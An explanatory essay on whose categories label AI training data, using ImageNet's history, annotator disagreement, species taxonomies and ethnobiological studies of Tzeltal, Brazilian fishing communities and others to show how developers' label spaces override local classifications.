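# Whose Categories Label AI Training Data When Communities Classify the World Differently

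## What does it mean for people to sort the world into different categories?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from examples that people have sorted. Someone labels a photograph "dog", labels a message "hate speech", or marks one of two chatbot answers as better. A program then adjusts itself until its outputs match those labels. Before the labeling starts, someone has to decide which labels are available, such as "dog" and "cat", or "dog", "wolf" and "jackal". Usually the developers or their clients decide. The people who apply the labels, or whose lives and knowledge the data describe, may sort the same things differently. When they do, the finished system uses the developer's categories, and the data may contain no record of the others.

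### Labels, taxonomies and ontologies

A label is the description attached to an item in a dataset that a model trains on. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025) gives the example of a picture of a dog stored with the word "dog". The label space is the fixed list of answers that an annotator may give and a model may learn. A yes-or-no question has two possible labels, while GoEmotions, a well-known collection of short texts labelled by emotion, has 28 (27 emotions and "neutral"). If an annotator's preferred answer is not on the list, the annotator cannot give it and the model cannot learn it.

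Annotation is the work of adding such information to raw data. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides it into labelling (naming the species of a plant in a photograph), evaluation (scoring an essay, or choosing the better of two AI responses) and production (writing a caption for a video). The paper treats all three as measurement, in which someone defines a concept, builds an instrument for it, applies the instrument and should then check the results. On this view, the label space is part of the instrument. Elicitation is a wider term for any procedure that draws out what people know or value, including surveys, sorting tasks, ratings and interviews. Some of these procedures let people answer in their own categories, while a multiple-choice form limits them to the categories it provides.

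A taxonomy arranges classes within classes, such as robins within birds and birds within animals. An ontology is broader because it covers all the kinds of things that a person, community or computer system treats as existing, and how they are related. These relations can include "is part of" and "is the mother of" as well as "is a kind of".

Philosophers and engineers use the word "ontology" differently. In philosophy, ontology is the study of what there is, and an ontology is a claim about the basic constituents of reality. In engineering, an ontology is a set of classes, attributes and relationships used to model a domain, as Gruber (2009) describes in *Ontology (Definition)*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* gives the example of software that warns of dangerous drug combinations, which may need few concepts from chemistry, and software that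 helps chemists make drugs, which may have no concept of a drug interaction, though neither is wrong about drugs. An engineer can also leave numbers out of an ontology because the software does not need them, while the same omission in a philosophical ontology would be a denial that numbers exist.

A community's ontology fits neither description perfectly. Ludwig and Weiskopf (2019), in *Ethnoontology*, use the word for the way a cultural group organises the world: its inventory of types of things, with their classes, properties and relations. They add that a category in this sense need not have a name. The community has not written this inventory down as a data file, and its members may well believe that it describes how things are. A developer can therefore sincerely describe a label space as only a practical list and still override the community's account of the world.

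### Two ways to disagree

Two people may label the same photograph of a fish differently even though they mean the same thing by "snapper", perhaps because the picture is dark, one of them is tired, or the instructions don't say whether young fish count. This is a disagreement in application. It differs from a disagreement in categories, where one of them doesn't divide fish up that way and picked "snapper" because the form required an answer.

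People often apply the same categories differently, and even one person may be inconsistent from one occasion to the next. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Using more annotators helps, just as repeating a measurement does in physics. If each annotator independently picks the right one of two labels 70% of the time, a majority vote of five is right about 84% of the time and a majority vote of fifteen about 95%.

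Statisticians have better methods than a plain majority vote. The classic one, from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, assumes that every item *i* has a single true label *z_i* that nobody observes. Each annotator *j* has a pattern of errors *a_j*, and their answer *y_ij* depends on both the true label and that pattern, with probability *p(y_ij | z_i, a_j)*. The method estimates the true labels and the error patterns together, so that careless annotators count for less.

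Models of the Dawid and Skene type assume that each item has one true label, *z_i*. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) reports interviews with data workers in Argentina and Venezuela and describes a task in which workers had to assign each face to one racial group: White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian, or Ambiguous. The classification did not make sense to many of the Latin American workers because it came from a US company and a US conception of race. Adding a thousand workers would not fix this, because their labels would yield a very precise estimate of how Latin Americans guess an American would classify a face. If 60% of annotators sort by one scheme and 40% by another, a larger pool makes it more certain that the final labels will follow the majority's scheme. The model can represent the other 40% only as people who make many mistakes.

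Clearer guidelines have a similar limit. They help when people share a category but apply it differently. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) began with about 50 pilot samples, which exposed gaps in the instructions. The researchers revised the instructions before having five people label each item independently. All five gave different labels on about 1% of items, though complete disagreement among five people is rare anyway. The remaining disagreements clustered in boundary cases. But guidelines can also raise agreement where people do not share the category. Venezuelan workers who are shown enough photographs with the American answers attached will learn to reproduce those answers. Their agreement would then be evidence that the training worked, but not that the categories describe Venezuelans. Harvey and colleagues make the general point that agreement bears on reliability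 (whether a measurement is repeatable) but does not establish validity (whether it is correct).

The two sorts of disagreement are hard to tell apart in finished data. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) studied how three research assistants labelled 1,677 short passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, choosing up to three of eight emotions for each. The two assistants who covered most of the book entered the same first emotion for 42% of passages and shared at least one emotion for 62%. One of them never combined anger with joy, while the other did so about 30% more often than chance would predict. Öhman and colleagues suggest that the two may think of the emotions differently, but the assistant who combined anger with joy also used slightly more labels overall, which makes the comparison less clear.

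In GoEmotions, which 82 people labelled, some raters merged one pair of neighbouring emotions, such as anger and annoyance, while keeping another pair apart, more than their general readiness to add labels would predict. So people who work from the same list can draw the lines between its categories differently, and neither an agreement score nor a tally of votes will reveal this. Whether two people share a category is therefore a matter of degree. They still share "anger" if they draw its edge in slightly different places, but not if those places are far enough apart.

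### Four kinds of mismatch

When two groups do not share a category, their schemes can fail to line up in four ways.

A single category in one language may be several in another. English has one word, "uncle", where Northern Sami, a language of northern Scandinavia and Finland, has three. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (2022) lists them: *eahki* for a father's elder brother, *čeahci* for a father's younger brother and *eanu* for a mother's brother. Converting these Sami labels into English is easy, but converting "uncle" into Sami requires going back to the family to ask which kind of uncle is meant.

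Several categories in one system may also be a single category in another. In an example from Ludwig and Weiskopf, the Aztecs grouped chemically distinct gems that they valued in religion and craft together as "turquoises". Splitting and merging are the same mismatch viewed from opposite sides, but it matters a good deal whether the labels come from the coarser or the finer system. If the developer's categories are coarser than the annotator's, some of the annotator's knowledge goes unrecorded, and if they are finer, the annotator has to guess at distinctions that he or she does not normally draw.

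These are the milder cases, since people can often learn a finer or coarser division in a few minutes. A missing word is also weak evidence of a missing category. *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (2023) compares nine concepts for siblings in eight languages and finds that none of the languages has a concise word for every concept. English speakers, for example, easily understand the idea of an elder brother even though English has no single word for it.

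A category in one scheme may also include some members of several categories in another. Renck, Apgaua and colleagues (2022), in *Cultural consensus and intracultural diversity in ethnotaxonomy*, quote a 68-year-old from Siribinha, a fishing village of about 500 people in north-east Brazil, who described *xaréu* and *bagre* as two *carregado* fish. The word means "loaded" in Portuguese, and many Brazilian fishing communities use it for fish they believe cause inflammation. They say people with wounds, measles, tumours or a skin rash should avoid these fish, as should women during menstruation or after childbirth. Biologists put *xaréu*, a jack, and *bagre*, a catfish, in different families.

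The category reaches wider still on Búzios Island, off the coast of São Paulo state. Begossi (1992), in *Food Taboos at Buzios Island (Brazil)*, found that islanders applied *carregado* to bonito, rays and sharks. Bonito have skeletons of bone and the other two have skeletons of cartilage, which puts them on opposite sides of one of the oldest divisions among living fishes. The islanders pointed to other things: conspicuous teeth, blood, fat, "strong" flesh, aggressive behaviour. When Begossi had the fat content measured, it did not differ between the fish that people avoided and the fish that they ate. Diet did differ. The fish that sick people avoided were mostly predators of other fish, and most of those that they accepted fed on invertebrates or plankton. So the category follows a pattern in nature, just not the pattern that a biological taxonomy follows. (It has loose edges too. Islanders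 named small sharks both as something to avoid when ill and as something to eat, and Begossi could not tell whether they had different species in mind.)

An image classifier whose labels are fish species could identify every fish in the boat correctly without helping a woman who gave birth last week work out which of them she may eat. Regrouping the biological families would not help, because the category *carregado* includes some members of a family and may exclude others. The developer could add a yes-or-no field for *carregado*, but only after learning that the category exists.

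Finally, a category may have no counterpart. Ludwig and Weiskopf report that the Nayaka of South India regard certain animals, and also stones, hills, cups and knives, as *devaru*, beings that have active, almost social relationships with people. A set of labels that separates persons from objects has no place for this category. Adding the word to the set would not help much, because being *devaru* depends on a relationship that a photograph of a cup does not show. Some critics think anthropologists have mistaken metaphors for beliefs in such cases. If so, the gap is one of translation and much smaller than it looks.

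Two ontologies can differ in one place and agree in many others, which Ludwig and Weiskopf call partial overlap. Much of the difference arises because people classify for different purposes.

### Values are categories too

Developers who want a model to behave well have to find out what people consider good behaviour, and they often do this, again, with a form that has fixed answers. Raters pick the better of two replies, or score a reply for "harm" or "respect", words that someone chose just as someone chose the list of species.

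Two raters might use a scale from 1 to 5 to score how respectful a chatbot's reply is when it bluntly tells an old man that he is wrong. One thinks that respecting adults means telling them the truth as equals, and gives the reply a 5. The other thinks that respect means deference to age, and gives it a 1. The average is 3, the score for a moderately respectful reply, but neither rater would accept that description. People who disagree about how to classify a fish can at least look at the fish again, but respect doesn't exist apart from people's judgments about it, so there is nothing to check that could settle which rater was right.

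In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic annotators rated AI responses for cultural appropriateness on a five-point scale. Each of the 50 most contested responses received both a 1 and a 5. Fourteen concerned politics, geopolitics and sect, and ten concerned religion and the sacred. Because the researchers selected the worst cases, the result shows how widely people who share a language can disagree, but not how often they disagree that widely. One response, to the question of whether a man can marry two women at the same time, scored 1, 1 and 5, and the main reason given for the split was "depth of jurisprudential scrutiny". The annotators seem to have differed over what an appropriate answer to a question of religious law has to contain, which looks more like a disagreement over categories than over how to apply them.

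### Communities, peoples and professions

"Community" here means any group whose members might be expected to share categories because they share a place, a language, a faith or a line of work. A fishing village is a community whether or not its people are Indigenous. "Indigenous peoples" is a narrower term with no single agreed definition in international law, and the United Nations' 2007 declaration on their rights does not define it. The usual reference is a 1989 International Labour Organization convention, which covers peoples who descend from a country's inhabitants at the time of conquest, colonisation or the drawing of its present borders, and who keep some or all of their own institutions. The convention treats self-identification as Indigenous as a fundamental criterion. Much of the evidence on differing categories comes from research with Indigenous peoples, who also have particular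 legal and historical grounds for wanting control over how others describe them.

Professionals and the people they serve can also classify the same thing differently. For *Reima*, Larrea-Killinger, Freitas and Rêgo (2019) interviewed 39 people in fishing and shellfish-gathering communities in Bahia about *reima*, a harmful quality of certain foods that is closely related to *carregado*. Skate, crab, pork, eggs and okra all have it. Clinicians in the region tend to understand *reima* as a popular account of allergy, with symptoms they can treat. The communities hold that it has no cure and that only time restores the body. If a clinic recorded these cases under "allergy", its records would be consistent, but it would have replaced its patients' category with its own.

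One member also cannot speak for a whole community. According to *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025), an annotator's choices reflect that person's own relationship with a culture or religion, not the whole of it. A developer who hires one fisherman from Siribinha to mark the *carregado* fish will get that fisherman's categories, which the rest of the village may not share. When Renck and colleagues tested how people there group fish in general, they found little agreement.

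## How do a developer's categories get fixed in an AI system?

Someone chooses each category in an AI system, and the category usually gets harder to change with each later step. ImageNet is a good example because its makers documented what they did and later tried to reverse some of it. It contains about 14.2 million photographs from the internet, sorted under 21,841 concepts, and developers trained many of the image-recognition systems of the 2010s on all or part of it.

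### From a list of nouns to a set of labels

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), written partly by people who built ImageNet, describes how that dataset got its categories. The ImageNet team wanted to illustrate English nouns, so it took its labels from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges them by the relation "is a" (a coffee table is a table). It then entered each name into image search engines, along with translations into other languages. The translations brought in more varied pictures but no new concepts, since every search began with an English noun. Anyone who wants to add a missing concept later has to collect new photographs or go through the old ones again.

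Next, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw one concept at a time with its WordNet definition and a set of candidate photographs. Their guidelines were to click on every photograph that contained the concept, whatever else was in it. Many photographs therefore had one official label when several others would also have been correct. Changing the guidelines meant paying people to look at the photographs again. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) describes how other researchers later relabelled part of the collection under a different procedure, which allowed several labels per photograph and left 3,500 photographs with none.

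The interface only let workers click or not click. They could not write "I would call this something else", so no later analysis of the clicks can recover the workers' own categories. Yang and colleagues add that people tend to say yes when asked whether a concept is in a picture. They also describe a separate problem with search engines, which return the most distinctive pictures for a concept even when a photograph cannot show it. For instance, a photograph often cannot show that someone is Bahamian, but a search will return people in traditional Bahamian costume, and workers then see those pictures.

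The team kept a photograph once enough workers had clicked on it, and required more agreement for concepts that are hard to picture. The votes determine which photographs belong under a concept, but workers cannot vote against the concept itself. Statistical models that weight workers by their reliability start from the same list of concepts. If the developer then publishes only the winning labels, nobody can check whether some group of workers consistently applied a concept differently.

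### Why a classifier cannot answer outside its list

Training builds the list into the mathematics. A typical image classifier computes a score *z_k* for each of its *K* categories and turns the scores into probabilities:

*p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]*

The denominator is the sum of all *K* numerators, so the probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose the categories are "bridegroom", "skier" and "cashier", and a photograph gets the scores 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the photograph shows a godfather at a baptism, no probability is left for "godfather". Low scores for all three categories don't change this. With scores of −10, −10 and −10, each category gets one third, just as it would if all the scores were +10. An even split means that the three categories scored equally, which is different from "none of these".

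The training loss, which training minimizes, is usually *−log p_y*, where *y* is the label in the dataset and *p_y* is the probability the model assigns to it. The loss falls as *p_y* approaches 1, and because the probabilities sum to 1, raising *p_y* lowers the total for the other categories. This treats the categories as mutually exclusive even when they aren't. ImageNet had two categories named "bridegroom", one for a man who has recently married and one for a man taking part in his own wedding. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 categories of people, and it correctly classified only 40% of the test photographs for the first "bridegroom", compared with 55.9% across all categories. They attributed this mainly to confusion with the second, although a man at his own wedding could reasonably belong in both.

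Developers can loosen the constraint of a fixed list. They can add an "other" category that lumps together everything they didn't list, have the system give no answer when the highest probability is low, or compute a separate yes-or-no probability for each category, so that a photograph may belong to several or to none. None of these lets the system name a category that is missing from the list. Somebody has to supply labelled examples of the new category and train the system further. The labelling usually costs more than the retraining, which can be fairly cheap because developers routinely reuse what a network learned from ImageNet for other tasks.

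### Measuring what a coarser label loses

Suppose a developer has 100 photographs of fish. Sixty carry one species label and forty carry another. Local people call 30 of the first sixty *saúna*, a name for the small ones, and the other 30 *tainha*, for the large ones. They have a single name for the remaining forty. (The counts are invented.)

Information theory measures how much a set of labels distinguishes between photographs, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The average per photograph is *H = −Σ p log₂ p*, where each *p* is the share of photographs with a given label.

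- Local labels, with shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4: 0.521 + 0.521 + 0.529 = 1.571 bits
- Species labels, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4: 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 bits

The difference is 0.6 bits per photograph, because for 60% of the photographs the species label omits whether the fish is small or large, and the two are equally likely. Anyone who has the local labels can work out the species labels, but the species labels alone aren't enough to work out the local ones. The photographs may still show the size of the fish, if there is a hand or a boat for scale, so the developer could recover the distinction by asking people to look again.

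Bits count distinctions but don't measure whether they matter. Information can also be lost in the other direction, since a village's names would lose information that the species labels keep if the village had one name for two species.

### Trying to take categories back

A dataset's categories become a standard once other people use it to compare their systems. From 2010 to 2017, ImageNet's makers ran a public competition on 1,000 of its categories. According to Luccioni and Crawford, the leading systems' error rate was about 25% in 2011, and a system called AlexNet cut it to 16% in 2012. (A photograph counted as correct if the right label was among the system's top five guesses.) Researchers could recognise AlexNet's result as a breakthrough because everyone was sorting into the same categories. Changing the categories would have made new results impossible to compare with old ones, and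 the organisers have kept them unchanged since 2014.

The full collection also had 2,832 categories of people, including racial and sexual slurs. In 2009 the team had removed entries that WordNet itself marked as offensive, but it missed many. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew attention to the rest with *ImageNet Roulette*, a website that applied the categories to photographs that visitors uploaded. That September The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that the ImageNet team had identified 438 categories as offensive in any context and another 1,155 as "sensitive". Twelve graduate students in one university department had done the flagging. The team explained that sensitive categories, such as those for religion or sexual orientation, may offend when applied inappropriately. It said it would remove 600,040 photographs.

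For a second filter, crowd workers rated how easily each of the remaining 1,239 concepts brought a picture to mind, on a scale from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues recommended against training on the 1,081 that scored below 4, which left 158. The raters gave low scores to words they didn't know. For example, "cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, got 1.70, while "peasant" got 3.36. Yang and colleagues see some benefit in this, because workers often mislabel unfamiliar things. But it also means that a category well known to one community can be filtered out because the raters come from another. When ImageNet (2021) announced the removal, it gave the total as 2,702, though the published counts imply 2,674.

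The cleanup only removed categories. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, argues that the whole list assumes a person is a self-contained individual, whereas many societies understand people through their relationships. The original list did include relationships, such as "great-niece", and "friend" and "stranger" remained after the cleanup. But a photograph cannot show whose friend someone is, so better terms for relationships would not have solved the problem as long as the label had to come from the picture alone.

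Removing categories from the official version of ImageNet also had little effect on what people used, and its makers had no way to recall other copies. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 models in a popular public library that had trained on the full ImageNet. One had used the cleaned version, although 20 of the models dated from after its release. Twenty-four had used the 2011 version, which the official site no longer offered, and 38 had used versions made by Google or Microsoft. Even in the cleaned version, 25,593 photographs from deleted categories remained under other labels.

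### Species as the backbone

Most large datasets of plants and animals use the biologists' hierarchy of kingdom, phylum, class, order, family, genus and species, which goes back to the eighteenth-century Swedish botanist Carl Linnaeus. *CrypticBio* (Manolache, Schouten and Vanschoren, 2025), a collection of 166 million images of easily confused species, is a good test of what this hierarchy allows because its makers care about local names. They warn that using only English names may marginalise Indigenous ones.

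The dataset contains observations identified to species level, each placed in the hierarchy of the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international database. It lists common names under each scientific name. For example, the entry for *Bellis perennis* has "common daisy", "English daisy" and "lawn daisy", while two earlier datasets each kept one name for the species. The published data contain English names, and a separate program lets users add names in other languages. About 30% of the species have two or more English names and 15% have none.

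This preserves words better than categories. A name that covers several species can appear under each, so a user could in principle reassemble the broader category. But *saúna* and *tainha* would both appear under one species, and nothing would show which name applies to which photograph, because the list describes the species and not the individual fish. Other projects treat names similarly. *MIRAGE* (2025), a test of agricultural advice, accepts common names in many languages as synonyms for one biological entity. *A cross-domain tropical species dataset with Chinese vernacular names* (2026) describes a language model that proposes Chinese names. An automatic check matches an English name to confirm that the model has the right species, but does not test whether the Chinese name is a good one.

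Benchmarks then use the hierarchy to measure how wrong an answer is. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, built a test with 1.86 million questions about 217,000 images. For the naming questions, they used only photographs with a complete lineage and a common name, so that every question would have an answer. Some of the common names were in Swedish, Danish or Norwegian, which would have penalised a model for answering correctly in English. They converted those names to English, so the test would now presumably penalise a model for answering correctly in Swedish.

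They also give partial credit for near misses. The score is twice the depth of the smallest group that contains both the answer and the correct label, divided by the sum of their depths. If phylum is level 1 and species is level 6, mistaking one species for another in the same genus scores 10/12, or 0.83. Two fish that share only a class score 4/12, or 0.33. Villagers in Siribinha call both the jack and the catfish *carregado*. The two fish are about that far apart, so confusing them counts as a serious error, though it would be harmless for a woman who wants to know which fish to avoid after childbirth.

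### How much of this is due to Linnaeus?

Some critics argued in 2026 that AI developers have inherited Linnaeus's practice of giving each thing one fixed place in a hierarchy, and that they apply it beyond biology to databases, image labels and even language models. Such a hierarchy cannot represent Indigenous classifications that put a plant in several categories at once or move it between categories with the season.

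Biodiversity datasets do inherit their ranks from eighteenth-century botany, and the ranks are there in the files. That inheritance is a less convincing explanation for AI in general. WordNet is also a hierarchy, but Yang and colleagues deliberately trained their classifier on categories that didn't contain one another, so the hierarchy played no part in the training loss. The rule of one category per photograph came from using probabilities that add up to 1, and developers drop it when they want several labels. ImageNet's categories of people came from a database of English nouns, which explains their faults more directly than botany does.

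The critics have not tested their further claim that a different structure would produce better AI. They support it by comparing ideas and describing Indigenous classifications. A test could train one system on species labels and another on local ones, then compare the advice each gives a farmer. Schmer-Galunder makes a related argument from German forestry. Foresters planted timber trees in regular rows and cleared everything else, which raised production at first but ruined the soil over several generations. This analogy is a reason to look for similar delayed harm from categories in AI, but nobody has yet measured such harm.

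### Do language models escape?

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT learns mainly from text that people wrote in their own words, and nobody gives it a list of classes. At each step it assigns probabilities to a fixed vocabulary of word fragments, but it can combine those fragments into any word, including *saúna*. It can therefore name categories that a classifier with *K* classes leaves out, though it may not use them without prompting.

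In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Bard) 14 questions, once each. The questions included "What is an ontology?", "What is a human?" and "What ontologies refuse your definition of the human?" Bard and GPT-4 gave several definitions of a human, including biological and cultural ones, but each started from a separate biological individual. The chatbots brought up alternatives, such as humans as interconnected beings, only when asked for them. They also tended to name individual Western schools of philosophy but group others as "Indigenous ontologies" or "African ontologies", though Bard and GPT-4 did mention Asase Yaa, the earth mother of Akan cosmology.

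The researchers also asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree. It still drew a lone trunk with no visible roots when they said the user was from Iran or asked in Persian.

The exercise collected one answer per question from chatbots that newer ones have long since replaced, so it gives examples of defaults but no estimate of how common they are. Haghighi and colleagues say it was not an exhaustive audit. What a chatbot reports about its own assumptions is also poor evidence of how it works, and most people would draw a tree without roots. Haghighi and colleagues make a stronger point about later training. After learning from open text, a chatbot usually goes through a stage in which people choose the better of a few ready-made answers. If no answer uses an evaluator's categories, the evaluator can't choose them.

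In *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026), Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag translated 100 English words with many meanings into nine languages and asked 16 models for five meanings of each translation. Depending on the model, an average of 20% to 41% of the meanings were missing from dictionaries of the language in question, and about 70% of these appeared in English dictionaries. One model used the French *cravate*, a necktie, for a rope, as if it had all the meanings of the English "tie". Asking for five meanings of a word that may have only two inflates the error rate, so the numbers are better for comparing models than for judging any one of them. But the large share of English meanings is hard to explain unless English is influencing the answers.

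*Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) reports no consistent lean towards one culture. When a prompt named no culture, the metaphors for time and death were closer to American metaphors than to those of some other cultures, but some of the metaphors for success were closer to another culture's. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) shows that the numerical representations inside multilingual language models can help identify words that have no single-word equivalent in another language, which multilingual dictionaries often leave out. So the models retain some distinctions that fixed lists have lost.

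However, models cannot retain what hardly anyone wrote down. *FishNet++* (2025) reported that Qwen2.5-VL, a leading open model at the time, correctly matched common and scientific names for 3.6% of marine species, compared with 40% for a set of birds. Its successors may do much better, but names used mostly in speech in one fishing village are a harder case than the names in that test.

Developers can also bring fixed categories back when they test or use a language model. *Language Unalignability* (2026) argues that tests across languages generally assume that every concept has an equivalent in the other language and can be translated back without loss. A model could do well on such a test by ignoring the concepts for which this assumption fails. Researchers also now use language models as annotators. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), seven models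 had to code descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures for 115 features that researchers had chosen in advance. The models' answers had to fit that list, no matter what other categories appeared in the text they had learned from.

### The case for one shared scheme

Developers have good reasons to want everyone to use the same categories. One is that shared categories make models easier to compare. Luccioni and Crawford object to many of ImageNet's categories, but they also complain that models trained on different versions of it are impossible to compare reliably. In biology, people need shared names to calculate how many species a dataset covers and to see which are missing. *BioCLIP 2* (2025), for example, describes a dataset that has about 868,000 species-level groups and covers 77.1% of the species that the main international list classes as threatened.

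Scientific categories also carry information that local ones may lack. A doctor treating a snakebite needs to know the species, or at least the type of venom, and relying on a local name that covers both a venomous snake and a harmless one could be fatal. Biologists revise their categories too. Rayeed and colleagues note that GBIF moved the group containing lizards and snakes from order to class in 2022, which left reptiles with an empty rank in their test. But biologists keep track of such changes, so a database can list *Felis concolor* and *Puma concolor* as names for the same animal, the cougar.

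Safety testing depends on stable categories too. Suppose a developer finds that dangerous medical advice has risen from 2% of a chatbot's answers to 4%. If the testers changed their definition of "dangerous" between the two measurements, the developer cannot tell whether the chatbot got worse.

These are reasons to have one scheme that everyone fills in, but they don't rule out recording others beside it. The argument against recording others is the work involved, which varies greatly with the kind of mismatch. If a local category combines whole species, someone who knows the category can go through the species list once, which for *CrypticBio* has 67,000 entries. If the local categories divide species by size or season, someone has to look at the photographs. At five seconds each, 166 million photographs would take one person about 115 working years.

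## Do different peoples classify plants and animals the same way?

Ethnobiologists study what peoples know about plants and animals and how they use them. Since the 1950s they have also compared how peoples classify living things, making theirs the longest-running test of whether human categories converge. Living things are a more favourable case than respect or harm because people can look at a plant or animal again, and researchers can compare everyone's categories with those of biologists. Peoples who agree about birds may therefore still disagree about values, but wide disagreement about birds would cast doubt on any shared list of categories.

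Different peoples agree fairly well on which kinds of large plants and animals exist. They agree less on how to group those kinds, and two peoples can know much the same facts but organise them differently.

### Berlin's ranks

Much of this research goes back to Tenejapa, a community in the highlands of Chiapas, Mexico, whose people speak the Mayan language Tzeltal. The anthropologist Brent Berlin studied their plant names in the 1960s and came to think that every folk taxonomy has the same few ranks. The highest rank is the kingdom (animals), followed by life forms (mammals), generic species (dogs), specifics (poodles) and varietals (toy poodles). An intermediate rank sits between life forms and generic species, but its members usually have no names.

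Berlin claimed that the ranks are universal, but not that the classes within them are. Tzeltal speakers have four main life forms of plants (trees, vines, grasses and herbs) and put cacti, agaves and bamboos in none of them. Another people could group plants differently without contradicting him. But his theory predicts roughly how many classes each rank will have, so researchers can test it by counting them.

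For *The Tenejapa Tzeltal Version of the Animal Kingdom*, Hunn (1975) spent nine months in and around Tenejapa recording what people called individual animals. He identified each animal's species himself or sent the specimen to an expert, then built up the categories from many pairs of local and species names.

| Rank | Berlin's prediction | Tzeltal animal categories, from Hunn | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
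| Kingdom | 1, often without a clear name | 1, with an ambiguous name | animal |
| Life form | 5 to 10 | 6 | bird |
| Intermediate | few or none with names | 41, of which 1 has a name | vultures |
| Generic species | the majority, about 500 | 342 | robin |
| Specific | fewer than generic species | 173 | black robin |
| Varietal | very few | 0 | none |

The fit is good, though Hunn was generous in places. He called 342 close to 500, and he reached six life forms only by counting small groups such as wasps and water bugs. The Tzeltal classification has ranks, but 137 of the 342 generic species, or two fifths, belong to no named larger group and come directly under the top rank. These include the bat, which people said has wings but isn't a bird, and the armadillo, which is hairless and has a back like a turtle's.

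It is also a composite of what different people knew. Most of the information came from six people, whose answers Hunn combined into the knowledge of an imaginary "omniscient informant". This informant distinguishes five kinds of robin, but everyone Hunn asked knew only two, three or four. People in the lowlands used "true robin" for one species, while people in the highlands might use it for another. A dataset that took the label "true robin" from both areas would have one name for two species.

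### Categories without names

A list of names also misses some categories. In *Covert Categories and Folk Taxonomies*, Berlin, Breedlove and Raven (1968) wrote the names of several plants and animals on slips of paper and asked Tzeltal speakers which names went together. People easily sorted the animals into one pile and the plants into another, although most of them had no ordinary word for either class. The researchers called such a class a covert category.

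Tzeltal does have words close in meaning to "animal". One is *chanbalam*, literally "snake-jaguar". Most people told Berlin and colleagues that it meant only certain large four-legged mammals. When Hunn later surveyed 23 people, eight applied it to every animal except humans, and the rest applied it to fewer animals. Hunn found better evidence of an animal category in how people count. Tzeltal speakers add an ending to each number depending on what they are counting, and they use *-koht* for all animals except humans and for nothing else. So they do have a category of animals, but anyone who asked only for a noun could easily have missed it.

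Lower levels of the classification held more covert categories. One man's class of trees had 166 members directly below it, 138 of them with no subdivisions. A researcher going by names alone could only have listed them alphabetically. Sorting the slips revealed at least thirty unnamed groups among the trees.

To check that such groups were real, Berlin and colleagues examined one in three ways. The group contained five vines: a large gourd, a bottle gourd, a squash, a pumpkin and a perennial squash.

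- They showed one man every possible set of three names and asked which plant was most different. He kept the two gourds together all three times that both appeared, and did the same with the squash and the pumpkin.
- He then divided the five step by step, giving a reason each time. He first separated hairy vines (the gourds) from spiny ones (the rest), and then used features such as the shape of the fruit and the colour of the leaves.
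- Finally he compared the plants two at a time. The gourds shared five of six features, and the squash and the pumpkin shared five of seven. The large gourd shared only one feature with any of the three spiny plants.

All three methods produced the same groups, and botanists also separate these gourds from these squashes. People who have to sort slips into piles will produce piles even if they had never grouped the plants before, but improvised piles would be unlikely to match across all three methods. Still, these are one man's answers about five plants, which the researchers chose as an illustration, and he could have remembered in one task what he had said in another. The researchers report that other people sorted these names similarly. People also commented on plants while collecting some 10,000 specimens, saying, for example, that certain plants "are companions". These comments are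 less systematic but harder to explain as a product of the test.

### Comparing folk trees with scientific ones

To compare whole classifications, researchers give people cards with the names of local species and ask them to put together the ones that "go together by nature". People then merge their piles into larger groups until this stops making sense to them, return to the original piles, and split those until that stops making sense too. Each person's groups form a tree. Two species that share one of the smallest piles are at distance 1, two that first come together one level up are at distance 2, and so on. The researchers average these distances over a group of people and correlate the averages with distances in the biologists' tree. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of distances rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean no such relation.

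Atran, Medin and Ross (2002), in *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge*, summarise their studies of this type with the Menominee (a Native American people in Wisconsin), other groups in the United States, and lowland Maya groups. The species included mammals, reptiles, birds, trees, palms and freshwater fish. The correlations averaged 0.75 at the level of generic species and about 0.5 with higher levels included. One would expect this if people mostly see the same basic kinds but differ over how to group them. All of these groups live in North or Central America, so the claim that every people does this rests on descriptive studies elsewhere, such as in New Guinea, and not on the correlations.

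In one of the best-known comparisons, López and colleagues (1997) had American undergraduates and Itza' Maya in the Guatemalan rainforest sort mammals. The taxonomy from each group's sorting correlated at about 0.5 with the scientific one. But *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish* (Medin, Ross and colleagues, 2006) reports that the students relied heavily on size, while the Itza' used a wider range of features, including where and how the animals live. The 1997 study could not show whether culture explained this difference, because the Itza' also knew far more about animals than the students did.

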